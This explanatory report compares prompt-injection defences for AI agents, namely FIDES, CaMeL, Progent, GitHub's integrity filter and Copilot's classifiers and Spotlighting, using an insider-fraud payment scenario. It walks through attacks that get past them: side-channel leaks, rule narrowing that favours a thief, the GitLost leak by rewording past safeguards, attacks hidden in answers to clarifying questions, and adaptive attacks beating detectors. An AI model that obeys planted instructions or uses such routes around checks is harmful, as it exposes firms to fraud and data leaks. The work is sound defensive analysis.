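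Microsoft acknowledges that its approvals are coarse and is asking developers how to explain them better. Prompts could also become so frequent that people stop reading them. Prudentia, a system built on FIDES, shows the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. According to *APPA* (2026), Prudentia also lets the agent choose between endorsing untrusted data and asking a person. That may reduce prompts, but the agent's endorsement of an account number would be meaningless without some independent record to check it against.

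### Tools without labels

Developers have to label each source of data themselves. According to the May announcement, FIDES would treat an unlabeled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a wiki search, it would have the same integrity as the firm's own instructions to the agent.

Microsoft's undated documentation gives the opposite default for tools, treating output from an unlabelled tool as untrusted. It advises developers to change this only if they have a closed set of tools they have fully checked. An individual piece of content without a label is still trusted, which may explain part of the difference. The documentation also describes a fallback where an unlabelled tool's output takes the combined label of its inputs. This works for a tool that reformats text, but if it applied to a wiki search, a trusted query could cause an untrusted page to be labelled trusted.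 A firm would be wise to label every tool explicitly, then check what happens when it adds one without a label.

The safer default helps when a developer forgets to label data, but not when the developer deliberately labels unreliable data as trusted. The documentation lists an internal database as an example of trusted data, alongside the developer's own instructions and signed configuration files. A developer who followed that advice for a supplier database that all staff could edit would be labeling any employee's edits as trusted.

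Microsoft tightened FIDES in the autumn without adding writer sets, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's notes. Version 1.25, from November, blocks calls when a tool's policy is invalid. Version 1.26 treats saved messages cautiously if they come back without a label, and ties each approval to the exact call the person saw. It also lets a firm supply its own code for labelling some of the messages that enter an agent's context. The entries for versions 1.24 to 1.26 don't list a new default for unlabelled tools, so if Microsoft changed it after the announcement, it probably did so between May and October.

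All of this assumes that the labelling software is sound. On 17 November someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the Agent Framework package to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Both contained code that steals credentials, according to Microsoft (2026), and both have since been removed. Eight days later, Microsoft said the framework's code repository would stay closed as a precaution, with no confirmed date for reopening.

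## CaMeL and Progent: fixing the plan and limiting the tools

Under FIDES, an agent can lose most of its useful tools once its main model reads an untrusted page. Two other designs from 2025 restrict the agent's actions without relying on one label for the whole conversation. CaMeL, from Google and ETH Zurich, has a model write the job as a program before the model sees any company data. Progent, from the University of California and the National University of Singapore, lets the model work step by step but checks each tool call against a list of rules.

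### A program written in advance

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The main model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but no files, emails or web pages. Suppose the user asks it to pay the bearings supplier's latest invoice, using the account on the "Supplier contacts" page. It might write this program:

1. Fetch the latest invoice from the bearings supplier.
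2. Fetch the wiki page "Supplier contacts".
3. Have the quarantined model copy the total from the invoice.
4. Have the quarantined model copy the supplier's account number from the page.
5. Send that total to that account.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a sixth step, because the main model has already finished writing the program.

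The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. If the program combines two values, the result carries the sources of both. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against the policy for that tool. If the policy required account numbers to come from a finance-only record, the interpreter would refuse step 5. The same program could still take the warehouse's opening hours from the wiki and send them to a driver.

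Without a policy on account numbers, the manufacturer still loses its €18,400, because the colleague's edit leaves the plan unchanged. The wiki tool also has to report who made each edit. If it gives only "company wiki" as the source, the interpreter can't distinguish a finance clerk's edit from a warehouse clerk's.

### What CaMeL costs and what it leaks

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Narisetty and colleagues take these figures from the CaMeL paper. CaMeL's 7-point drop is much smaller than the 23 points FIDES lost on o1, but the tests used different models.

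*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall. CaMeL also caused the largest fall in completed tasks on four of the five models.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that secrets could still leak from their system. A program can reveal private data when its steps depend on that data. For example, if a program visits an outside web page once for every overdue invoice, the page's owner can count the visits, even though no request contains a company figure. Errors can also leak data. If an attacker's text makes the program crash only when a private value meets some condition, the attacker can learn about that value by checking whether the next request arrives. Timing could leak data too, though their software reduces this risk.

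These are implicit flows of the kind Denning described. As with FIDES, a colleague could also use one to stop a payment, here by deleting the supplier's entry from the wiki so that step 4 fails.

### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and may set conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule could allow payments only to listed accounts and only up to €20,000. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. After a blocked call, the agent gets an error message and can try something else. The check doesn't use a language model, so an attacker's instructions can't make it allow a forbidden call.

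Companies, developers and users can write fixed rules that apply to every task, ranked by priority. A language model writes the remaining rules for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data, and can propose changes as results arrive.

Progent classifies each of these changes as a narrowing or an expansion. A change is a narrowing if the new policy allows no tool calls that the old one didn't, and an expansion otherwise. A solver, which is software that can prove or refute logical statements, determines which it is. Narrowings take effect automatically, while expansions need approval from a person or from settings chosen in advance, so the agent's permissions can't grow between approvals.

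In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for that. This expansion needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a narrowing limits messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

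On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. The rules written at the start brought the rate down to 2.5% by themselves. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in the main test, to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules instead, no attacks succeeded.

### How a narrower rule can protect the thief

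Progent checks the name of the tool and its arguments, such as an account number, but doesn't track how the model arrived at those arguments. Narisetty and colleagues point out that no layer that sees only tool inputs and outputs can observe what happens inside the model between them. Because Progent checks only tool calls, a firm can easily add it to an existing agent, whereas using CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent.

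Automatic narrowing could even work against the manufacturer. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bearings supplier, and the first set of rules allows payment to any account because nobody has given the account number yet. After the agent reads the wiki page, the rule-writing model limits payments to the account on that page, as it limited Slack messages to the name the agent had looked up. This change removes permissions, so it needs no approval. Progent would then allow a payment to the dishonest colleague and block one to the real supplier.

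A fixed rule would prevent this. If the finance department keeps a list of approved accounts and Progent forbids payments to any others, it doesn't matter where the agent found the account number. Progent's check is the small conventional program that Clark and Wilson's rule C5 calls for, but it is only as good as the list. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, which they often fail to do.

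Shi and colleagues don't claim to stop this sort of deception. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that someone who controls the source can change the facts and that "even a human cannot distinguish it". That may be true of hotel reviews, but a person can check a supplier's bank account by phoning the supplier.

### An independent test on a small model

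In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the test three times. Besides the standard attack, they tried one of their own, which presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to persuade the rule-writing model to permit it.

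| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed almost as many tasks with Progent as without it. The small model also wrote the rules in this test, which may explain much of the difference.

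Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with Progent being robust but does not prove it. Their adapted attack did worse than the standard one, possibly because its milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. The 2.6% may therefore reflect a poor attack more than a strong defence. The office tasks did not test Progent, because the model ignored those attacks even without it. The three runs gave similar results, but they all used the same tasks and attack text.

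They also didn't try attacks like the false account number, which need only the tools and arguments the rules already allow.

Ma and colleagues used a stronger method, in which a second model rewrites the malicious text over six rounds, guided only by each version's success rate. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 7.7% of these attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defence. This is better evidence that Progent can withstand an attacker who adapts, but the attacker was again trying to trigger an action the user hadn't asked for.

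### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo suits agents that follow a fixed plan, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction that doesn't come from the user, such as a prompt to log in before checkout. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

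| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's program can't include a step that the agent learns about only after the program starts. Progent can add permissions as it goes, but its rule-writing model did poorly at choosing among 27 to 39 tools. The model's mistakes accumulated until Progent was blocking nearly every useful tool.

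These figures probably understate how well both designs would work in an office. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL and Progent are supposed to handle surprises by asking. The models are also old, and newer ones should write better rules for Progent, though they still couldn't write a CaMeL program for an instruction they haven't seen.

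AgentDyn's attackers are outsiders. For example, they can place text in an advertisement on a web page but not in the page's main text, because Li and colleagues assume that site owners wouldn't sabotage their own sites. Inside a company, the attacker may have written the main text. An agent that learned to trust a page's main text and distrust the text around it would do well on AgentDyn but still follow a dishonest colleague's instructions.

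### When the task is "do what the ticket says"

How much an insider can do under either design depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sort requests into three types, which would look like this at the manufacturer:

- **Fully specified:** "Pay €18,400 to this account", followed by the number.
- **Parameters open:** "Pay the invoice in this file."
- **Action open:** "Deal with this morning's finance tickets."

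A fixed plan works very well for the first request, because the request doesn't depend on anything a colleague has written. For the second, the firm also needs a rule about the account number, such as CaMeL's check on sources or a list of approved accounts in Progent. The agent can't plan the third request completely in advance, because the user has asked it to choose its actions based on what other people have written.

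Suppose one of the tickets states that the bearings supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number for paying the outstanding invoice. The ticket might be genuine, but even if a dishonest employee wrote it, an agent that pays the new account is still doing what the user asked. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. A fake guide can get the agent to run the attacker's script without containing any hidden command. Kim, Choi and Lee think it is unreasonable to expect users to foresee this when they word a request.

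With no defence, GPT-4o-mini carried out 87.5% of the planted attacks on action-open tasks and at most 63.9% on either of the other two types. Progent kept the rate at 11% or below for all three. On many action-open tasks, it did this by initially giving the agent permission only to read. The agent could then open the ticket about the supplier's new bank but couldn't act on it until someone approved broader permissions, even if the ticket was genuine.

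CaMeL could handle some tickets with a fixed menu of request types. The program would ask the quarantined model which of, say, four types of request a ticket contains, then run the steps written in advance for that type. A corrected delivery address could go straight through, while new bank details would go to a finance clerk who phones the supplier. The employee could choose among the four procedures but couldn't add a fifth. Someone would have to write the menu, and a person would have to handle any ticket that didn't fit it.

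No general method exists for deciding which of these tasks a firm can make safe. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

### Asking the user

The usual answer is to ask the user to approve the proposed action. On AgentDojo, approval makes little difference to Progent. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time even when software approved every expansion of permissions, and only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval. Tickets are harder because they often contain a legitimate reason for the rule-writing model to request more permissions. The clerk's decision then matters much more, and studies of how people respond to approval requests are discouraging.

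In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these overreaching actions. Another group, which first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, let through 60%. This group could have set any rule to "never", but set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask" and then usually approved the action when asked.

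Some of those actions were arguably helpful, and no real money was at stake, so the 40% isn't an estimate of how often a finance clerk would approve a fraud. The standing-rules group also included people Yan recruited later, without random assignment. But the participants saw a plain description of each action, so confusing technical language can't explain the result.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment with its coding agent. During each session, researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen at least 50 requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the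 same commands.

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, but interviews and surveys suggest that many users aren't careful. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests, and only 3 read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. The requests can also be unhelpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 in which the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

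Anthropic's automated check isn't subject to fatigue, but it has the same limitation as Progent. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because planted text in tool results could influence it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check therefore can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a query or made it up. The same would be true of an account number from the wiki.

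Asking the user a question can also help an attacker. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) removed one detail from each user's request so that the agent had to ask for it, then added a malicious instruction to the reply. Attacks on o3 succeeded 34.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% when the request was complete and the instruction arrived in a tool result. At the manufacturer, an agent might ask the clerk for the supplier's new account number, and the clerk might paste it from the ticket. CaMeL would then record the clerk as the source, and the number would pass any policy that trusts the user.

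Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that users look harder at them, and that a firm should ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. CaMeL makes this fairly easy because it writes the whole program before running any of it. A clerk could read the five steps of the payment once and notice that the account number comes from the wiki and needs checking.

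## GitHub's agentic workflows: filtering content by its author's standing

CaMeL and Progent control what an agent can do with a colleague's text. GitHub also controls which text its agents can read, based on who wrote it and who has since accepted it. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents on jobs such as sorting bug reports, writing tests and updating documentation. It left public preview on 28 October 2026 and is available for every repository on github.com, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). GitHub's integrity filter is probably the closest a commercial product has come to Biba's strict policy.

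### Five levels

A repository holds a project's files and the discussion about them. People report problems in issues and propose changes to the files in pull requests. To accept a pull request, someone merges it into the default branch, which is the project's main version. GitHub gives each item one of five integrity levels:

| Level | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and anything on the default branch, whoever wrote it |
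| Approved | Items from the repository's owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within a public repository instead of from an outside copy; recognised bots; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Items from past contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Items from people new to GitHub or with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Items from accounts on a block list |

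Whoever sets up a workflow chooses a minimum level. Suppose the minimum is `approved` and the agent requests a list of open issues. The request goes through a gateway, a separate program that the agent doesn't control. The gateway fetches the issues, works out the level of each, removes and logs those below `approved`, and passes the rest to the model. Items from blocked accounts never get through, even if the minimum is `none`.

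The levels come from GitHub's records of accounts and merges, so, as with FIDES's labels, nothing written in an issue can raise them.

The agent receives a shorter list. If staff have filed two reports of a fault and customers have filed nine, an agent asked how common the fault is might answer "two reports". A person could find the other nine in the log, but the agent would have no reason to doubt its answer.

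### A guard and a monitor

The gateway splits this work between two components, according to *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* by GitHub Next, the company's research group. A guard written for GitHub's data attaches tags to each item. For example, it tags a collaborator's review comment as approved. A reference monitor then compares the item's tags with those the agent requires, without interpreting any of them.

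Each item o has a set of tags I(o), and the agent requires a set of tags M. The agent may read o only if o has every required tag (M ⊆ I(o)). For example, an approved item might have the tags {unapproved, approved}, and a merged item {unapproved, approved, merged}. An agent that requires {unapproved, approved} could read both, but not a stranger's issue that has neither tag.

This keeps the monitor small and lets GitHub add new kinds of data without changing it. Jira, a system for tracking tickets, would need only a new guard. But the monitor can't detect when a guard gets a label wrong, and the most questionable decisions are in the guard, including the rule that everything in a private repository counts as approved.

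### Filtering before reading, or restricting afterwards

The filter applies Biba's rule against reading data of lower integrity, with the workflow's minimum as the agent's level. It checks each item separately, so one stranger's comment doesn't make the whole discussion unreadable. The agent never reads anything below the minimum, so its level never drops and it keeps its tools throughout the run. FIDES instead lets an agent work with untrusted data and then restricts what it can do.

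GitHub's approach suits agents that don't need to read text from strangers. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports does, so GitHub's *Example* sets the filter's minimum to unapproved for GitHub's own sorting agent, Repo Assist. The agent can then read text from less trusted authors, but the filter doesn't compensate by restricting what the agent can do.

Those limits come from a separate mechanism called safe outputs. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the agent can read GitHub but can only queue changes. Once the agent stops, ordinary software checks the queue against the actions the workflow allows, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted links. GitHub's *Security Architecture* also describes a second model that looks for threats before a separate job applies the changes. Safe outputs might allow Repo Assist to label and comment on issues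 but not to change code.

Biba's model uses one level to govern both reading and writing. GitHub Next describes an equivalent rule for writing, but in practice whoever sets up the workflow chooses the minimum level and the allowed actions separately. GitHub recommends a minimum of `approved` or `merged` for agents that change code, but the documented settings don't stop someone from combining a minimum of `none` with permission to open pull requests. The protections also don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

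Another gap may arise when one agent writes text for another. GitHub counts comments from its own automation account as approved. If a sorting agent uses that account to post a summary of a stranger's issue, the summary would be approved even though the issue isn't. An agent restricted to approved content could then read the stranger's claims in the summary. Biba's rule against writing to a higher integrity level would prevent this.

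The notes that agents save between runs pose a similar problem. Since version 0.64.3, released on 29 March 2026, the software has stored these notes separately by integrity level. According to GitHub, each run can read only notes from its own level and above.

### How a maintainer endorses a stranger's issue

Suppose the manufacturer publishes its parts-ordering program in a public repository and has an agent fix reported bugs. The agent's minimum integrity level is "approved". Lena, a customer with a new GitHub account, opens an issue saying that the program rounds prices incorrectly. Her issue's level is "none", so the agent doesn't see it.

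Omar, who maintains the program, reads the issue and reproduces the fault. He adds an approval label, a tag chosen by the firm, such as "human-reviewed". This raises the issue to approved, so the agent can read it on its next run and propose a fix. If a colleague merges the fix, it rises to merged. A comment from another stranger under Lena's issue would presumably stay at none, because the gateway grades comments separately.

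Omar could also add Lena to a list of trusted users, which would raise everything she writes. When several rules apply to an item, the gateway uses the first that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the item stays out.
2. If the item has a refusal label, such as "needs-security-review", it drops to none.
3. If the author is a trusted user, the item rises to at least approved.
4. If the item has an approval label, it rises to at least approved.
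5. Otherwise, the item keeps its original level.

Firms can also enable endorsement by emoji reaction. A thumbs-up or heart from someone with approved standing raises an item to "approved", while a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". A disapproving reaction overrides both an approving one and an approval label, and the block list overrides everything.

The order is sensibly cautious, but one person is enough for each endorsement, and that person may not have checked anything. People use a thumbs-up to mean "I agree" or "I've seen this", so a maintainer who gives Lena's issue a thumbs-up out of politeness would also clear it for the agent.

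Approval labels have a different weakness. The documented rule depends on whether the label is present, not on who added it, and a sorting agent may be allowed to add labels. GitHub Next's example of approval labels includes "triaged", which a sorting agent might well use. A stranger who fooled that agent could get their own issue endorsed for a more powerful agent. The firm should therefore allow only people to add approval labels.

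GitHub also lets authors edit their own issues after approval. The approval label applies to the issue as a whole, and the integrity rules include no step that removes it after an edit. Before relying on these labels, a firm should test what its agent sees if Lena rewrites her issue after Omar has approved it.

### Private repositories

Most of a company's internal work is in private repositories, where the filter does much less. If nobody sets a minimum, the software uses `approved` for public repositories and `none` for private and internal ones. These defaults date from version 0.60.0, released on 17 March 2026, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). GitHub's guide from July still gave `approved` as the public default, and Rojas's account of the October release mentions no change to either.

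Raising the minimum to approved in a private repository would make little difference, because every item there already counts as approved. The filter would still remove items with a refusal label or from a blocked account. But it would treat a warehouse clerk's issue about a supplier's bank account the same as one from the finance director, whereas FIDES's writer sets could be used to distinguish the two.

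With reactions switched on and the minimum set to "approved", any employee with access could also hide a colleague's text from the agent. If an accounts clerk opened an issue warning that a supplier's new account number was fraudulent, the colleague behind the fraud could give it a thumbs-down, which would hide the warning from the agent but not from people.

GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter depends on maintainers being trustworthy. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments throughout a repository, the filter will still label them approved. GitHub Next points out that the firewall, the isolated environment the agent runs in, and safe outputs limit the damage. Those defences might stop an agent from sending data to an unknown website, but they would not help it recognise a false account number.

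*Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) describes one campaign in which attackers extracted secrets from private repositories using stolen access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. GitHub can hold suspicious workflows for approval, but not in private repositories.

Once a firm discovers a stolen account, its security team can add the account to a single block list for the whole organisation, and every workflow will then hide that account's items. Binance could have used something like this for Engineer B's edits. But the list also hides everything the employee wrote before the theft, and it doesn't catch text that colleagues have copied into their own items. GitHub also notes that setup steps that run before the agent starts use a filter that doesn't apply the block list.

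### What "merged" adds

Only a minimum of `merged` filters out an employee's text until someone has accepted it. Suppose the manufacturer moves its "Supplier contacts" page into a file in a private repository and sets the purchasing agent's minimum to `merged`. If a warehouse clerk opens an issue claiming that the bearings supplier has changed banks, the agent won't see it. To reach the agent, the clerk has to change the file on the default branch.

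A merge doesn't by itself prove that a second person was involved. If the repository's settings allow it, the clerk can merge their own pull request or change the default branch directly, and GitHub will label the result merged either way. A firm can prevent this by enforcing review. A rule requiring particular reviewers became generally available in early 2026, according to GitHub's *March '26 enterprise roundup* (2026). With review enforced, getting a false account number merged would take two GitHub accounts, which is a form of separation of duty.

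The reviewer would see one account number replaced by another and have no way to tell which was correct, so someone from finance would still have to review the change and phone the supplier. An attacker with two stolen accounts, as in the Binance theft, might make the change with one and review it with the other.

The merged level also covers anything accepted before the firm introduced the review rule, and it seems to cover a pull request's description as well as its file changes. Reviewers usually focus on the files, and authors can edit the description later. An instruction placed there might reach the agent at the highest level without anyone approving it.

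The setting also rules out a lot of work. An agent that reads only merged material can't handle tickets, because tickets don't get merged. The firm could give ticket work to another agent with a lower minimum, but that agent would read colleagues' unchecked claims.

### What the filter removes in practice

GitHub publishes reports on the filter from the public repository where it develops Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report — 2026-03-19* (2026) lists 1,543 removals across 52 runs in the week to 19 March 2026. Of these, 1,473 happened on 19 March, two days after the new defaults arrived. Nearly three-quarters occurred when agents asked for lists of issues.

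Removals surged again on 6 April, reaching 940 that day, up from a previous rate of about 67 a day. A single workflow that reported on the organisation's health was the main cause. GitHub then considered whether that agent had a legitimate need for the hidden items and should have a lower minimum. In the week to 18 May, the total had fallen to 33, mostly from an agent that sorted issues, according to GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report — 2026-05-18* (2026).

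These figures count removals, so an issue listed in ten runs can count ten times. Most of the hidden items were probably ordinary reports from strangers rather than attacks. The fall between March and May could reflect changes to a few workflows. The reports show that the filter was working and that it withheld information some agents needed. They provide no evidence about private repositories, where the default settings would filter out only people on the block list.

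### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack in which an issue in a public repository made an agent reveal a private file. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that responded to assigned issues, could post public comments, and could read other repositories in the same organisation. The researchers disguised their issue as a request from a sales executive, and the agent fetched an introductory file from a private repository and posted it publicly. A small change of wording got past the model's built-in safeguards, which were supposed to prevent this.

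The researchers used their own repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts much of the blame on a workflow with too many permissions. According to GitHub, an agent can read other private repositories only if someone gives its workflow a token that covers them.

It is unclear why the integrity filter didn't hide the issue, since a stranger's issue should fall below the default threshold for public repositories. The researchers may have opened it from an account with standing in their own repository. The text may also have bypassed the gateway, because the issue that starts a workflow can reach the model separately from the items the agent looks up later. GitHub sanitizes that text by removing content such as suspicious links and hidden markup, but this wouldn't remove a polite request in plain English.

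Noma published with GitHub's knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). GitHub didn't respond to The Register, a technology news site, and had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation when the story broke, as The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported.

An employee trying the same attack would have a better chance of getting past the filter. Suppose a warehouse clerk can open issues in one private repository but can't read the finance department's. If an agent can read both, the clerk could open an issue asking it to copy a finance file into a comment. The filter would treat the clerk's issue as approved, and the agent would be a confused deputy.

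The integrity filter can't prevent such leaks, because GitHub Next designed it to track secrecy without yet enforcing it. The October release added isolated environments meant to stop leaks between repositories, according to Rojas. Firms can also require a person to review an agent's changes before the software applies them. That reviewer would be more likely to notice a finance file in a warehouse discussion than a false account number.

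## Microsoft 365 Copilot and ServiceNow: what workplace products check

GitHub's filter grades an item by its author before an agent reads it. Microsoft 365 Copilot has many checks, but almost none depend on who wrote the text. By late 2026 Copilot included Cowork, an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings, posts messages and edits files for its user. A false document can therefore lead to an action as well as a wrong answer.

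The table lists the main checks that Microsoft documents.

| Check | Secrecy or integrity | Use of author or edit history |
|---|---|---|
| User's read permissions | Secrecy | None |
| Sensitivity labels | Secrecy | None |
| Injection classifiers | Integrity | None, only the text |
| Marking of retrieved text | Integrity | None |
| Block on outside email (optional) | Integrity | Only the sender's domain |
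| Authoritative sites (optional) | Integrity | None, only the site |
| Citations | Integrity, if the reader follows them | None, but the reader can look them up |
| Approval of actions | Both | None |

### Permissions and sensitivity labels

Copilot works with the permissions of whoever is using it. According to Microsoft, it can't use a document to answer a user who can't open that document. Text in a file can't change this rule, but the rule covers only reading. It determines whether a finance clerk's Copilot may open the "Supplier contacts" page, regardless of how many other people could have edited it.

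Microsoft also says permissions limit prompt injection, since an attacker can reach only what the user can. But the user may have access to far more than the attacker does, which makes Copilot a confused deputy.

Permissions can also fail to keep secrets when an assistant's answer goes to someone other than the user. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a case where Alice uses an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. Instructions hidden in the email make the assistant draw on files that Bob may not read and include their contents in the draft in disguised form. The attack can work even if a person reviews both the email and the reply. Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, want software to confirm that everyone involved may read every document used to produce an answer. An integrity version of their rule would require everyone who could have changed those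 documents to have authority over the decision. FIDES's writer sets could express that rule, but Copilot's documented checks include nothing like it.

A sensitivity label records how secret a file or email is, with values such as Public, Internal and Confidential. Copilot's answers and new files inherit the labels of the content they draw on, so Copilot already tracks secrecy roughly as taint tracking would track integrity. An administrator can also stop Copilot from processing items with a chosen label. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot may still cite those items but doesn't use their contents. The block doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and the software doesn't scan files that users upload with a prompt.

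A firm could try to adapt these labels by creating one called "Unchecked" and blocking Copilot from processing any file that carries it. But a file can have only one sensitivity label from its own organisation at a time, so a document about salaries couldn't be labelled both unchecked and confidential. Biba gave his transport database two levels to avoid this problem. The firm would also have to stop the people who edit a file from changing its label.

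### Classifiers and marked text

An injection classifier is a model trained to recognise text intended to give an AI system instructions. Microsoft runs such classifiers at several points in Copilot and sells one, Prompt Shields, to developers. Microsoft says it trains Prompt Shields on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it.

In July 2026 Microsoft was previewing a similar check in Defender for Office 365, its email security service, with general release planned for early September. Defender looks for injected instructions before a message reaches a mailbox and quarantines messages that contain them as phishing. The check is on by default for customers with the Plan 2 licence, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). Copilot can read any shared mailbox its user has access to, so the article recommends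 licensing every shared mailbox that receives outside email. The manufacturer might well have such a mailbox for invoices. But Defender's check doesn't cover an employee's edits to a wiki page, because they aren't sent by email.

Microsoft calls classifiers probabilistic, meaning they make attacks less likely to succeed but can miss some. One reason they miss attacks is that they learn from attacks already collected, while an attacker can write a new one. Another is that the same words can be honest or dishonest. A manager might write "Use the figures in this report, not the earlier draft" after correcting a mistake, and Eve might write the same sentence in her false sales report. The difference is whether the writer is responsible for the figures, which the wording doesn't reveal.

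Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances. They would be easier for an employee with Copilot than for an outsider, because the employee could test different wordings on their own account before putting one where a colleague's Copilot will read it.

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, according to Narisetty and colleagues. Human attackers reached a 100% success rate. The defences included two detectors, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. Narisetty and colleagues don't list Prompt Shields among the twelve, so the study provides no failure rate for Copilot, but it is still a good reason to distrust a low failure rate measured on a fixed set of attacks.

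Narisetty and colleagues also cite work by Jia and others on a detector called Attention Tracker, which separated attacks from ordinary text perfectly on standard benchmarks. On a different dataset it missed 69% of attacks, and it missed all of them when the attackers manipulated only the separators between pieces of text.

Microsoft's other method, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. It has three forms:

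- **Delimiting** puts a random marker before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** inserts a special character throughout the text, for example between words.
- **Encoding** converts the text into a code that the model can read, such as base64.

In each form of Spotlighting, the system prompt tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text. This works only if the model complies, and the attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat Spotlighting more than 95% of the time. Microsoft lists Spotlighting among the techniques it uses internally but doesn't specify which Copilot features use it. The published version marks a finance director's page and a clerk's page the same way. Like a classifier, it also wouldn't stop the model from copying a false account number.

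EchoLeak, a flaw revealed in 2025, let an attacker take company data by sending an email with instructions for Copilot. The user didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers that year, according to Servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*, which gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

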